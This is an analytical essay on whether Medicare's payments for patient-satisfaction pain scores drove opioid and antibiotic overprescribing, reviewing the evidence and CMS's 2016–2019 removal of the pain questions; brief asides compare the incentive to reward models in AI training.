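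Two Asian studies also link receiving antibiotics to patient satisfaction. Wong, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Help-seeking and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough in a Chinese primary care*, followed 455 patients in Hong Kong and found that those who received antibiotics had 2.8 times the odds of being satisfied. Only 31 patients received them, and some of those never returned the diary that asked about satisfaction. The published interval, 1.3 to 3.9, looks surprisingly narrow for so few patients. In Sri Lanka, *Point-prevalence survey of outpatient antibiotic prescription at a tertiary medical center* reports 1.9 times the odds of satisfaction among antibiotic recipients, a borderline result. Only 22% of these recipients knew they had received an antibiotic, so fulfilling a wish for antibiotics can't be the main explanation. Most satisfied patients there cited getting medication as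 a reason.

Two other studies found no overall difference. Staub, Pellegrino and colleagues (2022), in *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations*, surveyed US veterans who had seen a doctor for a cold or similar infection. On a scale from 18 to 90, satisfaction was 67.7 among those who had received antibiotics and 66.9 among the rest. Only a third of the veterans replied, and some were describing a visit from more than two years earlier. Of the 67 who recalled the visit and said they had not received an antibiotic, more than half had in fact received one.

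*Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* (Coenen, Francis and colleagues, 2013) draws on fresher reports from 2,690 adults with coughs in 13 European countries. About 93% were satisfied with the consultation, and antibiotics made no significant difference to satisfaction overall.

Both studies nonetheless found lower satisfaction among patients who wanted antibiotics and did not get them. In the European study, patients who hoped for antibiotics but did not receive them had 0.39 times the usual odds of being satisfied. If 95% of patients were normally satisfied, about 88% of this group would be. Among veterans who remembered their visit correctly, those who expected an antibiotic but did not receive one scored 16.6 points lower than those who neither expected nor received one. Only 32 veterans in this part of the analysis went without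 antibiotics, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

*Effects of patient beliefs regarding the need for antibiotics and prescribing outcomes* (Cziner, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested the role of expectations with questionnaires from 2,710 urgent-care visits in five US states. Patients rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they had thought they would need an antibiotic, and how satisfied they were. Among adults with low expectations, a prescription made no difference to satisfaction. At higher expectations, patients who got antibiotics were more satisfied and those who didn't were less satisfied. The pattern for children was similar but not statistically significant, probably because there were only 431 of them.

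This helps explain why studies disagree. Suppose an antibiotic prescription raises satisfaction by 10 points among patients who expected one and has no effect on other patients. In a clinic where 70% of patients expect antibiotics, the average effect is 7 points, which a modest study would probably detect. In a clinic where 10% expect them, the average effect is 1 point, which most studies would miss. O'Connor and colleagues found estimates of the share of patients who expect antibiotics ranging from 10% to 74%.

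Expectations can't explain everything, though. Only 14% of the Hong Kong patients expected antibiotics, compared with 45% of the Europeans, yet it was the Hong Kong study that found an overall effect. Cziner and colleagues asked about expectations after the visit, when patients already knew what they had received. Someone who leaves with a prescription may decide they had needed one all along. The researchers shifted the expectation scores to allow for this and got the same result, but asking patients before the visit would have been better.

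Patients' wishes are a poor guide to who will benefit from antibiotics. Coenen and colleagues found that patients who hoped for antibiotics were no sicker than the others, and their symptoms cleared up at much the same rate with or without the drugs. Doctors who give in to these patients will overprescribe.

Randomized trials test cause and effect better. In some, doctors gave patients a delayed prescription, to use only if they didn't improve. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* describes two British trials in which these patients were less satisfied than the comparison group, though only one difference was statistically significant. Results from a New Zealand trial tended in the opposite direction, and a Spanish trial found no significant difference. Refusing a prescription outright would probably lower satisfaction more than delaying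 it. Still, these results suggest that doctors can reduce antibiotic use without upsetting most patients.

### What clinicians say about satisfaction scores

Many clinicians say that satisfaction scores affect what they prescribe. In a survey that Zgierska and colleagues published in 2014, over 48% of doctors reported prescribing opioids inappropriately because of questions about patient satisfaction. A state medical society designed the survey and sent it to its own members.

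That figure is weak evidence about doctors in general. Only 155 doctors replied, about 4% of the society's members, and those with a grievance had the most reason to reply. If none of the members who didn't reply had prescribed opioids for this reason, the true share would be about 2%. More than half of those who replied worked in emergency medicine, and 59% said their pay depended partly on patient ratings.

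Interviews give a better idea of how the pressure might work. Mazurenko, Andraka-Christou and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic*, interviewed 12 hospital doctors, 9 nurses and 2 nurse practitioners from one hospital system in the Midwest. All but two thought hospitals were contributing to the epidemic, and several blamed Medicare's use of patient surveys in setting payments. A nurse described a patient with a stomach disorder who kept returning to the emergency room, where staff gave pain medicine "for the sake of patient satisfaction scores".

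One doctor told the researchers that a hospital "does not get paid" when patients report poorly controlled pain. This greatly overstates the penalty, since the survey affects only a tiny share of a hospital's payments and pain was just one of its topics. Some clinicians may have been responding to a penalty they believed was much larger than it was.

In the same interviews, people gave other reasons for prescribing that would remain if pain questions were removed from a survey. One doctor admitted giving patients a 30-day supply of pills so they wouldn't run out and come back within the month, which would count against the hospital as a readmission. Others blamed standard order forms that listed the same opioid for every patient after a knee replacement, or emergency staff rushing to clear beds.

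Munoz-Plaza, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Integrating qualitative research methods into care improvement efforts*, interviewed nine doctors about prescribing antibiotics for sinus infections. The doctors worked at Kaiser Permanente, a large California health system that paid doctors a bonus for good patient ratings. They agreed that ratings played some part in unnecessary prescribing but disagreed about how much. One described a colleague who overprescribed antibiotics and probably had the best scores in the region. Another gave in to angry patients because they would otherwise go to other doctors until one agreed. Doctors would have that motive even without surveys.

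Clinicians also have a stake in the answer. Few people like being graded, and doctors whose pay or jobs depend on ratings would benefit if Medicare or an employer stopped using them. Blaming a survey is also easier than admitting to poor judgment. But confessing to unnecessary prescribing is embarrassing even with an excuse, while telling stories about colleagues is not. These accounts are useful evidence of what clinicians believe but poor evidence of how many prescriptions the scores have caused, because doctors can't easily know what they would have prescribed without the scores.

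The surveys' defenders have interests too. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, reviewed the literature and concluded that better patient experiences are associated with better clinical outcomes and less use of health care, roughly the opposite of what Fenton and colleagues had found. Ron Hays, a co-author, later gave a talk in which he listed the review among the responses the CAHPS team had to make to "misinformation" about its family of surveys, which includes HCAHPS (Hays, 2016). Another co-author, Alan Zaslavsky, also worked on the Sanghavi study. These ties don't make the review or the Sanghavi study wrong, and the Sanghavi study has a stronger design than Fenton's.

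### How a mistaken belief can raise prescribing

If doctors believe that prescriptions raise their scores, paying for scores can increase prescribing even when the belief is false. Suppose a doctor earns a bonus of *a* dollars for each point of satisfaction and believes that a prescription adds *g* points. Let *k* be what an unnecessary prescription costs the doctor, in dollars' worth of guilt, trouble and legal risk. A doctor who weighs only these things will write the prescription when

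*a* × *g* > *k*

This formula does not include the real effect of prescriptions on satisfaction. Suppose the doctor believes that a prescription adds 4 points, and *k* is $20. With a bonus of $3 per point, the doctor expects to gain $12 and refuses. With a bonus of $6 per point, the doctor expects to gain $24 and prescribes. If prescriptions do nothing for ratings, the doctor does not receive the extra money, but the patient has still received an unnecessary drug because of the bonus.

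Some evidence suggests that clinicians' beliefs about patients matter this much. Coenen and colleagues asked clinicians whether each patient wanted antibiotics. When clinicians thought so, the odds of a prescription were 12 times higher, after adjustment for symptoms and for what patients reported. When patients actually hoped for antibiotics, the odds were only 2.5 times higher. If a patient would otherwise have a 40% chance of a prescription, that chance would rise to 89% if the clinician thought the patient wanted antibiotics, and to 62% if the patient actually hoped for them.

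The clinicians failed to notice about half of the patients who had hoped for antibiotics, and a third of those they thought wanted antibiotics had not hoped for them.

The 12-fold figure probably overstates how much a clinician's belief that the patient wants a prescription affects prescribing. Clinicians recorded their impressions in the same notes as the prescription, so some may have justified prescribing by concluding that the patient had wanted it. Medical judgment also matters. In Hong Kong, the strongest predictor of a prescription was the clinician's belief that antibiotics would help, which was a stronger predictor than an outright request from the patient, although both estimates were very imprecise.

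Doctors get little useful feedback that could correct a false belief. Coenen and colleagues also asked clinicians whether each patient had left satisfied. The clinicians identified 15 of the 123 patients who were not satisfied, hardly better than guessing. Survey results can arrive months later as an average over many patients, so a doctor cannot connect a score with a particular prescription. Doctors who always give in also never learn how their patients would have reacted to a refusal.

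In AI training, a reward model can have the same role as the doctor's belief about a patient, as it did with the goodbyes of Meta's chatbot. The developer can check the reward model's predictions against real clicks, which is easier than checking what a doctor believes.

The Michigan results are therefore compatible with the clinicians' complaints. Hospitals that prescribed more opioids got no better pain scores, but their doctors may have prescribed more in the hope of better scores. Conversely, even if antibiotics reliably pleased patients, a bonus might be too small to change anyone's prescribing, or a doctor might refuse on principle.

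The evidence that incentives change what doctors order is weaker, at least in observational studies. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for back pain, but doctors who accept such contracts may differ from those who don't. In the Hong Kong study, private doctors prescribed antibiotics in 17.4% of visits, compared with 1.6% for public doctors. Private doctors may have feared losing paying customers. But they also rated their patients' illnesses as more severe than public doctors did, although the two groups of patients rated their own illnesses similarly, so private doctors may have sincerely believed that more of their patients needed antibiotics.

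If doctors overprescribe because they mistakenly believe that refusing a prescription lowers their satisfaction scores, Medicare or an employer could stop tying pay to those scores, or someone could show doctors that refusing rarely lowers them. Informing doctors would be cheaper and would preserve any benefit of the payments, but it would fail where the belief is true, as it seems to be for patients who arrive expecting an antibiotic.

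## What happened when payment depended on patient surveys

Hospital VBP allows a more direct test of whether paying for satisfaction changes care. Researchers can compare participating hospitals with those Medicare left out of the program, and participants that had much more to gain under the scoring rules with those that had less.

### From survey answers to dollars

Medicare withheld 1% of participating hospitals' base payments for inpatient care in fiscal 2013 and raised that share by a quarter of a percentage point each year until it reached 2% in fiscal 2017. *Moneyball in Medicare* (Norton, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that the patient survey counted for 30% of a hospital's total score in the first three years and 25% in fiscal 2016. The rest of the fiscal 2016 score came from death rates and other outcomes (40%), spending per patient (25%), and adherence to recommended treatment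 steps (10%).

The survey part of the score covered eight topics, including pain management. For each topic CMS calculated two figures and kept the higher one:

- **Achievement** (0 to 10 points) compares the hospital with other hospitals. A score below the median earns nothing, and matching the average of the best tenth of hospitals earns 10.
- **Improvement** (0 to 9 points) compares the hospital with its own earlier score.

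Suppose 70% of patients at the median hospital say staff always controlled their pain well, and the best tenth of hospitals average 78%. A hospital at 74% is halfway between the two and earns about 5 achievement points. A hospital at 66% earns no achievement points, but if it started at 62%, it has moved a quarter of the way to 78% and earns about 2 improvement points.

CMS gave hospitals up to 10 points on each of eight survey topics and up to 20 more for consistency, so pain alone was worth 10 of the 100 possible points. A hospital received all 20 consistency points if it beat the median on every topic. Otherwise, the number depended on its worst topic.

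Take a hospital with $50 million in base Medicare payments, and combine the 2% withholding with the fiscal 2016 weights:

$50,000,000 × 2% = $1,000,000 withheld

$1,000,000 × 25% = $250,000 for the patient survey

$250,000 × 10/100 = $25,000 for pain management

At the 1.75% that Medicare actually withheld in fiscal 2016, each result would be an eighth lower.

The $25,000 is pain's share of the withheld money, but a hospital could win or lose more than that. Medicare pays back everything it withholds, and most hospitals score far below 100, so each point has to be worth more than its nominal share. The formula is

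net change in payments = *w* × (*s* × *T*/100 − 1)

where *w* is the share withheld, *T* is the hospital's total score, and *s* is a multiplier that CMS sets each year so that bonuses and penalties cancel out. In fiscal 2015 *s* was about 2.58, and a hospital broke even with a score of about 39. The best hospital scored 92.86 and gained 2.09%, while the worst scored 6.6 and lost 1.24%. With that multiplier, going from zero to full marks on pain would bring the hospital in the example about $64,500, and possibly more if pain was also its worst topic and was holding down its consistency points.

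Few hospitals improve that much. Norton and colleagues calculated what nearly 3,000 hospitals would gain by moving up a tenth of the national ranking on one measure. The median gain was under $5,000 a year for the survey topics and about $20,000 for spending per patient. Some hospitals would gain nothing, usually because they already had the maximum score.

These are small sums for a hospital, and Norton (2024), in *Economic Incentives in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, gives further reasons to expect a weak response. The bonus or penalty arrives about two years after the care, and the clinicians who make treatment decisions don't receive it directly. Neither applies to AI training, where each update changes the same model that produced the answer. A weak response from hospitals would therefore be poor evidence that a small reward weight has little effect on a chatbot.

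### Whether patients' scores improved

The best evidence that hospitals did improve pain management in response to payment comes from *The Role of Patient Satisfaction in Hospitals’ Medicare Reimbursements* (Liu, Gauri and Jindal, 2020). No other measure improved in response to payment. Liu, Gauri and Jindal first matched hospitals by their estimated likelihood of being in the program, to make the groups comparable. They then used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at hospitals outside the program from the change at hospitals in it. If pain scores rose by 3 points at participating hospitals and by 2 points elsewhere, the estimated effect of payment would be 1 point.

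Liu and colleagues concluded that dropping pain from the formula might make the program less effective at raising satisfaction. A critic of the survey could draw the opposite lesson, because pain, the only topic on which hospitals responded, was also the one doctors had warned about.

A New England Journal of Medicine study of the program's first four years found no meaningful gain in patient experience. Hospitals outside the program improved by similar amounts, according to a summary by AONL, a US association of nursing leaders. The estimated effect on patient experience was −0.092 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.307 to 0.122.

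Both results can be right, because the New England Journal study combined the survey topics into a single measure. If payment raised pain scores by 0.3 standard deviations and left the other seven topics unchanged, the combined measure would rise by only about 0.04 or 0.05, well inside that interval.

This explanation does not apply to *Patient hospital experience improved modestly, but no evidence Medicare incentives promoted meaningful gains* (Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues, 2017), which tested each topic separately. It compared 3,033 hospitals in the program with 419 outside it and found no significant difference in the trend for pain management. Only cleanliness differed, with progress slowing more at the hospitals in the program.

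Differences in method might account for some of the disagreement. Papanicolas and colleagues looked for a change in the yearly rate of improvement and assumed there was no sudden jump when the program began. If hospitals made a one-off push on pain, a standard difference-in-differences comparison could detect it more easily than their model. Their comparison group was also awkward, consisting of 379 Critical Access Hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, and 40 hospitals in Maryland, which has its own payment system and quality incentives. They got similar results after matching hospitals more closely, though this left them with fewer hospitals.

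The pain result could also be due to chance. Eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result when there is no real effect. The true figure is probably lower because scores on different survey topics tend to move together, and it would be something of a coincidence for the false positive to fall on pain. Still, the evidence that payment raised pain scores is mixed, and the evidence that it improved patients' experience in general is poor.

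Papanicolas and colleagues found that the share of patients who rated their hospital 9 or 10 out of 10 rose from 64.3% in 2008 to 70.9% in 2014, with most of the gain coming before the program. Participating hospitals improved by 1.51 percentage points a year up to 2011 and by 0.56 afterwards. Improvement also slowed at the other hospitals, from 1.28 points a year to 0.47, so the slowdown at participating hospitals doesn't by itself show that the payments caused it.

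AONL reported an explanation from Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association, who said Medicare had published these measures for several years before tying payment to them. Hospitals may have already made the easy improvements. The comparison hospitals also published their scores, so Papanicolas and colleagues measured the effect of adding payment to publication. The combined effect of the two may have been larger. This matters for the complaints about opioids, because any pressure doctors felt from a public pain score, or from a hospital's own bonus scheme that used the score, could have continued after Medicare stopped basing payments on it.

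### Hospitals with more to gain

Norton and colleagues avoided the problem of finding a comparison group by looking only at hospitals in the program. They asked whether a hospital improved more on a measure when it had more to gain from that measure:

change in score = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (points gained by moving up a tenth of the ranking) + hospital characteristics

Points here refer to the hospital's total score. If hospitals respond to the incentive, *β*₁ should be positive. For pain management it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.98 when the researchers also controlled for the hospital's incentives on every other measure. Both figures were statistically significant.

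The effect was small. Moving up a tenth of the ranking on the overall hospital rating, one of the eight survey topics, added half a point to the total score on average. If moving up on pain added a similar amount, a typical hospital's pain score, which averaged about 70%, rose by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points more in a year than that of a hospital with nothing to gain. Pain did not stand out, because with all the controls, hospitals also responded on doctors' communication, explanations of medicines, discharge information and the overall rating. Of the 18 measures the researchers tested, nine showed the expected response and one showed the reverse.

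A fairly serious objection to this result is that the hospitals with no incentive were often already at the top. They averaged 85.9% on the overall rating, compared with about 69% for the others. A hospital at the top has less room to improve and is likely to slip back after a lucky year, so the same pattern could appear even if nobody responded to the money. Norton and colleagues controlled for size, ownership and several other characteristics, but not for each hospital's starting score on the measure.

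In a follow-up, *Moneyball in Medicare: Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Norton, Lawton and Li (2020) did control for it, using data from 2015 to 2018 on about 2,700 hospitals. They examined spending per patient and survival after heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The largest difference was between hospitals with no incentive and hospitals with any incentive, but larger incentives brought further gains in survival. In the later published version, they add that hospitals in the most competitive markets responded more strongly.

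They did not test the patient survey, and managers may care more about deaths than about survey answers. But if the pattern holds for surveys too, the small sums involved are not a good reason to dismiss the doctors' complaints, and halving the weight on a disputed question would change behaviour much less than removing the question from the formula.

### Pain scores and opioids

None of these studies measured opioid use. A hospital can raise its pain score by giving more opioids, but also by having nurses answer calls sooner, giving milder drugs on a regular schedule, or warning patients before surgery how much pain to expect. Liu and colleagues' result is compatible with any of these.

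Norton and colleagues describe Hospital VBP as an example of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, and opioid use fits that description. Hospitals could earn points for controlling pain well, but none of the 26 measures in the fiscal 2015 formula tracked how many opioids they used. This is a theoretical reason to suspect overprescribing. In the Michigan comparison, however, hospitals that sent surgical patients home with more opioids had no better pain scores, so take-home prescriptions may not have raised scores.

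Medicare's records contain little information about drugs given during a hospital stay, because Medicare pays the hospital one sum for the whole stay, drugs included. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, examined the problem in *Opioids and alternatives in hospital settings* (2019). CMS monitored the opioids that patients obtained through Part D, Medicare's prescription drug benefit, but had no similar program for opioids given in hospitals.

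Congress had asked whether that arrangement itself encouraged opioid use, since a hospital that receives a fixed sum saves money by using cheaper drugs. MedPAC found no clear sign of this. Morphine cost as little as 5 cents a dose, but aspirin cost 2 cents, and both opioids and their alternatives came in cheap and expensive forms. MedPAC acknowledged that other incentives, including the effect of pain treatment on patient experience, might influence clinicians more than drug prices do, but it did not estimate how much.

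### Prescribing after the payments ended

A fall in opioid prescribing after Medicare stopped paying for pain scores would be hard to attribute to the payment change, because much else changed at the same time.

In 2016, Medicare decided to drop pain from the payment formula. That March, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidelines on when primary care clinicians should start, continue and stop opioids for chronic pain, and at what doses. The same year, New York barred clinicians from prescribing more than a seven-day supply of opioids for acute pain. In 2017, CMS issued its own guidelines to restrict the opioids that Medicare patients could receive. These other measures would all tend to reduce prescribing, so a simple comparison of the years before and after would probably overstate the effect of the payment change.

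The date the incentive ended is also unclear. Fiscal 2016 payments mostly reflected care from fiscal 2014. Because of this delay, hospitals lost their financial reason to improve their pain scores as soon as new surveys stopped counting toward future payments, well before the last payment that counted those scores. A researcher who treated the last payment as the end of the incentive could mistake an early response for part of the general decline.

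A better test would compare hospitals that had a lot to gain from pain scores with hospitals in the same state that had nothing to gain. Suppose take-home opioids fell by 20% in the first group and by 17% in the second. The CDC guidelines and state limits applied to both groups, so the difference of 3 percentage points would be a reasonable first estimate of the effect of ending the payments. The estimate could still be wrong if the top-ranked hospitals, which had the least to gain, followed the new guidelines more closely. The study would also need to link each patient's Part D prescriptions to the hospital that started them, which MedPAC listed among its options for better monitoring.

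### Programs that cut opioids and tracked satisfaction

Some health systems have deliberately reduced opioid prescribing and tracked their satisfaction scores. These programs help show whether hospitals need generous prescribing to keep patients satisfied, but they can't show whether survey-based payment caused overprescribing.

*Reducing Opioid Overprescribing by Educating, Monitoring and Collaborating with Clinicians* (Gupta, Lindstrom and Shevatekar, 2020) describes a program for 165 clinicians at 33 outpatient clinics in Illinois. From August 2016, each clinician received a quarterly graph comparing their long-term opioid prescribing with that of their colleagues, who were not named. The health system also taught clinicians about the CDC guidelines and gave them patient handouts about tapering off opioids.

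Opioid prescriptions had been flat since the start of 2015. They dropped by about 7% when the program began and then by almost 2% a month, which implies they were about 30% lower after 16 months. Over the whole period, they averaged 19.6% below the earlier level. Patient satisfaction rose from 92.1% to 95.1%.

There was no comparison group, and the CDC guidelines had come out five months earlier, so some of the decline would probably have happened without the program. The satisfaction figure is also weak evidence about how patients taking opioids long-term felt. It measured how well clinicians communicated and whether patients would recommend them, and it covered the clinics' patients in general, most of whom were presumably not taking opioids long-term. If 2% of patients were, and half of them became dissatisfied, the average would fall by only one point, which better communication with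 everyone else could easily hide.

Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, studied patients who had just had keyhole surgery on the hip. In October 2018 their New York hospital system replaced each surgeon's own prescribing habits with a limit of 20 opioid tablets. The average prescription fell by 56.5%, from the equivalent of about 33 tablets to between 14 and 15. The 88 patients treated before the change rated their pain control 4.78 out of 5 on average, and the 25 treated afterwards rated it 4.76. About the same share of each group needed a refill.

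This is encouraging, but 25 patients is very few. Bloom and colleagues designed the study to detect a change of about a third of a point on the five-point scale, so it could have missed a smaller decline. They did not adjust for differences between patients, and people who return surveys may differ from those who don't. New York's seven-day limit also took effect partway through the earlier period, so some "before" patients had surgery under the stricter rules.

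The researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as satisfied, and by that measure satisfaction with pain control rose from 95.5% to 100%. But the 25 later patients gave an average score of 4.76, with nobody below 4, so six of them must have given a 4. Medicare's scoring counts only the most positive answer, so a hospital would have received no credit for those six.

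## How Medicare withdrew the pain questions, 2016 to 2019

In January 2016, CMS assured hospitals that its payment program gave them no reason to prescribe opioids. By October 2019 it had taken pain out of the payment formula, rewritten the survey's pain questions, stopped publishing the answers and then removed the questions altogether. If anything, the evidence of harm got weaker over that period, because the Michigan comparison, published in 2017, found no better pain scores at hospitals that sent patients home with more opioids.

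### The original questions

Three of the survey's 32 questions were about pain. According to CMS's *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse* (2016), a webinar for hospitals, patients first reported whether they had needed medicine for pain during their stay. The 73% who said yes then reported, on a scale from "never" to "always", how often their pain was "well controlled" and how often hospital staff did "everything they could to help you with your pain".

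The words "everything they could" drew the most criticism. In a letter to CMS that April, the American Hospital Association (2016) called the question containing them particularly concerning. Suppose a patient with a broken wrist gets ibuprofen and an ice pack, a nurse explains why the staff would rather not give oxycodone, and the pain becomes bearable. The patient can honestly report that the pain was well controlled, but "always" would be a strange answer to the question about doing everything, because the staff could have done more. That question made no allowance for good reasons to withhold a treatment. It also required a judgment about which of the remaining treatments would have been sensible, which patients are badly placed to make even though they know whether they still hurt.

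The association also complained that asking about "medicine for pain" might suggest to patients that drugs were the best or only remedy. The wording also meant that hospitals got no credit when nurses relieved a patient's pain without drugs, because the patient could truthfully answer that they had needed no medicine and skip the other two questions.

The American Medical Association's *Patient satisfaction surveys need to better address pain management* similarly pointed out that CMS did not ask whether staff had discussed alternatives such as ice packs, better positioning or physical therapy. The association also objected that only the answer "always" earned credit, and argued that the simplest way for doctors to raise their scores was to prescribe opioids more freely. Its claim that a hospital was penalized unless the patient answered "always" was overstated, because CMS compared hospitals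 by the share of patients who gave that answer, and at a typical hospital about 30% did not.

### CMS's defence of the survey

Lemeneh Tefera, a doctor at CMS, and William Lehrman, who ran the survey, presented the webinar. They pointed out that none of the questions mentioned opioids or favoured one treatment over another. They argued that good pain management also includes talking to patients about pain and telling them what to expect.

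They also calculated that the pain score affected only about 0.055% of a hospital's base payments. They concluded that there was clearly no incentive to prescribe opioids, but there was still a small one.

They next argued from timing. Opioid prescriptions rose every year from the early 1990s to a peak in the early 2010s, and overdose deaths rose fastest in the early 2000s. Hospitals first used the survey in 2006, CMS first published scores in 2008, and the scores first affected payments in 2012. The survey therefore can't have started the epidemic, though it could have made it worse from 2008 onwards. The payments began at about the time prescribing peaked, so they can't explain the rise, and a large effect on national prescribing would be hard to reconcile with these dates.

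### Hospitals that graded individual doctors

CMS and its critics agreed that hospitals were misusing the scores. CMS designed the survey to compare whole hospitals, and its questions covered all the doctors and nurses a patient had met. But hospitals collect the answers before sending them to CMS, so they can match the answers to their own records and work out a score for each doctor.

CMS required at least 100 completed surveys a year before a hospital's results could count toward payment, and encouraged hospitals to get 300. A single doctor may have far fewer. If 70% of a doctor's patients would answer "always", a sample of 20 surveys could easily show anything from 50% to 90%. With 300 surveys, the range narrows to roughly 65% to 75%. CMS also adjusted hospitals' scores for differences among patients, but did not do this for individual doctors.

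Tefera, Lehrman and Conway made this complaint in *Measurement of the Patient Experience*, published in the medical journal JAMA in May 2016. They objected that many hospitals were tying the scores to individual doctors' pay, which was "contrary to the survey's design and policy aim" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS officials to hospitals*).

The Society of Hospital Medicine, an association of doctors who work in hospitals, also reported in *SHM Submits Comments to CMS on OPPS Proposed Rule* that many hospitals linked the scores to bonuses for individuals or groups. It warned that fear of poor scores could lead to dangerous prescribing.

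A hospital could make the pain score a tenth of a doctor's bonus, whatever weight Medicare gave the score. A payment worth 0.055% to the hospital could therefore worry a doctor, and Medicare could drop pain from its own formula without changing what that doctor earned.

CMS told hospitals that it strongly opposed grading individual staff this way but could not prevent it. The survey was in the public domain, and CMS did not oversee what hospitals did with their own data.

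Some complaints were about the wrong survey. HCAHPS covers only adults who spent at least one night in the hospital as inpatients, so a patient who gets an opioid in the emergency room and goes home the same day never receives it. Yet much of the clinicians' testimony came from emergency medicine, where hospitals may use other surveys that a change to HCAHPS would not affect.

### Taking pain out of the payment formula

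CMS's explanations did not satisfy the doctors and hospitals. The American Hospital Association told CMS that clinicians believed the link between pain scores and payment encouraged opioid use. The Association of American Medical Colleges had endorsed a bill to remove the link, according to its *CMS Releases OPPS Final Rule*. Medical Economics' *AMA wins pain management rule change* credits the American Medical Association with raising the issue with CMS.

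In July 2016, about two months after the JAMA article, CMS proposed to stop counting the survey's pain questions toward hospital payments. Hall Render's *CMS Proposes Changes to Pain Management Assessments Under Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2016), a law firm's summary, says hospitals would keep asking the questions and CMS expected the change to be temporary. The agency was also studying whether the survey was connected to the opioid epidemic. Anesthesiology News' *CMS Proposes Removing Pain Questions From Payment Calculations* (2016) quotes the agency's aim of reducing "even the perception" of financial pressure to overprescribe.

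CMS adopted the proposal that November in *Medicare Program* (2016), a long rule mostly about payments for outpatient care. The change applied from fiscal 2018, which began in October 2017. In its press release, CMS (2016) acknowledged the concern that the questions influenced prescribing but wrote that there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect". It said it was removing pain from the formula anyway "to eliminate any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe medications".

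A fact sheet that CMS (2016) issued the same day is worded more carefully. The agency said it was "not aware of any scientific studies" linking pain scores to opioid prescribing and was making the change "in an abundance of caution". This describes what was known in 2016 more accurately, since few researchers had studied the link.

CMS kept publishing the pain scores. It explained in the fact sheet that the survey was the only source of nationally comparable data on pain management, including how well hospitals treated different groups of patients.

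Many people confused ending the payments with ending the questions. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *CMS Removes Pain Management Questions from HCAHPS Survey* (2016) welcomed the decision, but its title was wrong. Pain News Network, a news site for people in pain, made the same mistake in its headline, *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*. Someone asked the Quality Reporting Center, a CMS contractor, when hospitals should stop collecting the answers, and it replied that the questions were still part of the survey.

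### Why an agency might act without evidence

The usual justification for a precaution is that one mistake would be much worse than the other. Let *p* be the probability that paying for pain scores causes overprescribing, *H* the harm if it does, and *B* the benefit of keeping the payment. Dropping the payment is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *B*

Suppose the harm, counted in addictions and deaths, would be 20 times as large as the benefit. CMS should then drop the payment if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the doctors are right, even if it thinks they are probably wrong.

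If the 0.055% of payments at stake was too little to change how doctors prescribed, it was probably also too little to make hospitals treat pain better, so CMS gave up little by removing it. Still, pain was the only topic on which Liu, Gauri and Jindal later found that payment had raised scores, so the incentive may have had some benefit.

Doctors' mistaken beliefs about the payment were a separate reason to remove it, since they could affect prescribing too. CMS first tried to correct those beliefs, with the webinar in January and the JAMA article in May, and by July it was proposing to remove the payment. Six months is a short time to change the minds of a whole profession, but the rumour would be easier to refute once the payment was gone than while even a small one remained.

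Politics probably mattered too. A bill was already before Congress, and the main associations of doctors and hospitals favoured a change, so CMS risked having Congress decide for it. By acting first, CMS could stop tying payment to the pain questions but keep asking them and publishing the scores, at least for a while.

This reasoning is weak because it can justify dropping almost any measure. Professionals rarely like being graded, and they can usually describe a serious harm that grading might cause. If a serious allegation is enough, an agency could lose one measure after another to untested complaints. CMS responded reasonably in 2016. It took a reversible step, promised research and kept collecting data that would help show whether the step was right, but two years later it decided to stop collecting that data.

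### Asking about communication instead

CMS had been testing new questions since 2016. In slides for hospitals (CMS, 2017), it announced that "Pain Management" would become "Communication About Pain" for the 2018 survey. In its *Justification for changes to the Pain Management questions in the HCAHPS Survey*, CMS called the revisions minor and said the new questions kept the structure of the old ones but removed ambiguities in their wording.

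In the new opening question, CMS asked whether the patient had had any pain and did not mention medicine. It then asked how often staff had talked with the patient about how much pain they had and, in the last question, "about how to treat your pain". A nurse who explained why ibuprofen was a better choice than oxycodone could now earn an "always" for doing so. The new wording met most of the objections to the old wording, including the complaint that hospitals got no credit for discussing treatments other than drugs.

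The revision was not as minor as CMS suggested, because it changed what the survey measured. Staff can talk to patients about pain without relieving it, so a hospital could in principle have had an excellent score for communication about pain while many of its patients were in severe pain. The new scores also could not continue the old series, because patients no longer reported whether their pain was well controlled. The last patients to answer that question nationally left the hospital in December 2017.

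Some outside groups supported the new version. The Leapfrog Group, which publishes hospital safety ratings, saw it as a way to discourage overprescribing and wanted CMS to publish the results sooner than planned. CMS never published them. It took the old scores off its website in July 2018, according to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0166*, and no pain scores have replaced them.

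### Why the new questions went too

In November 2017, President Trump's opioid commission recommended removing pain questions from patient surveys entirely, so that no provider would have a reason to offer opioids to raise its scores. It also called for a policy to stop hospital administrators from misusing patients' ratings. Medicare had already stopped counting answers about pain toward payment, and the questions about pain control were due to end in two months.

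CMS took up the first recommendation in July 2018. In the proposed version of its *Medicare Program* (2018), CMS planned to drop the communication questions for patients discharged from January 2022. According to The Beryl Institute's (2023) summary of the plan, until then hospitals would see their 2018 results in confidential reports, and CMS would publish results on its website from October 2020. If CMS thought the questions might be dangerous, it is hard to see why it would keep asking them for more than three years and start publishing the answers partway through.

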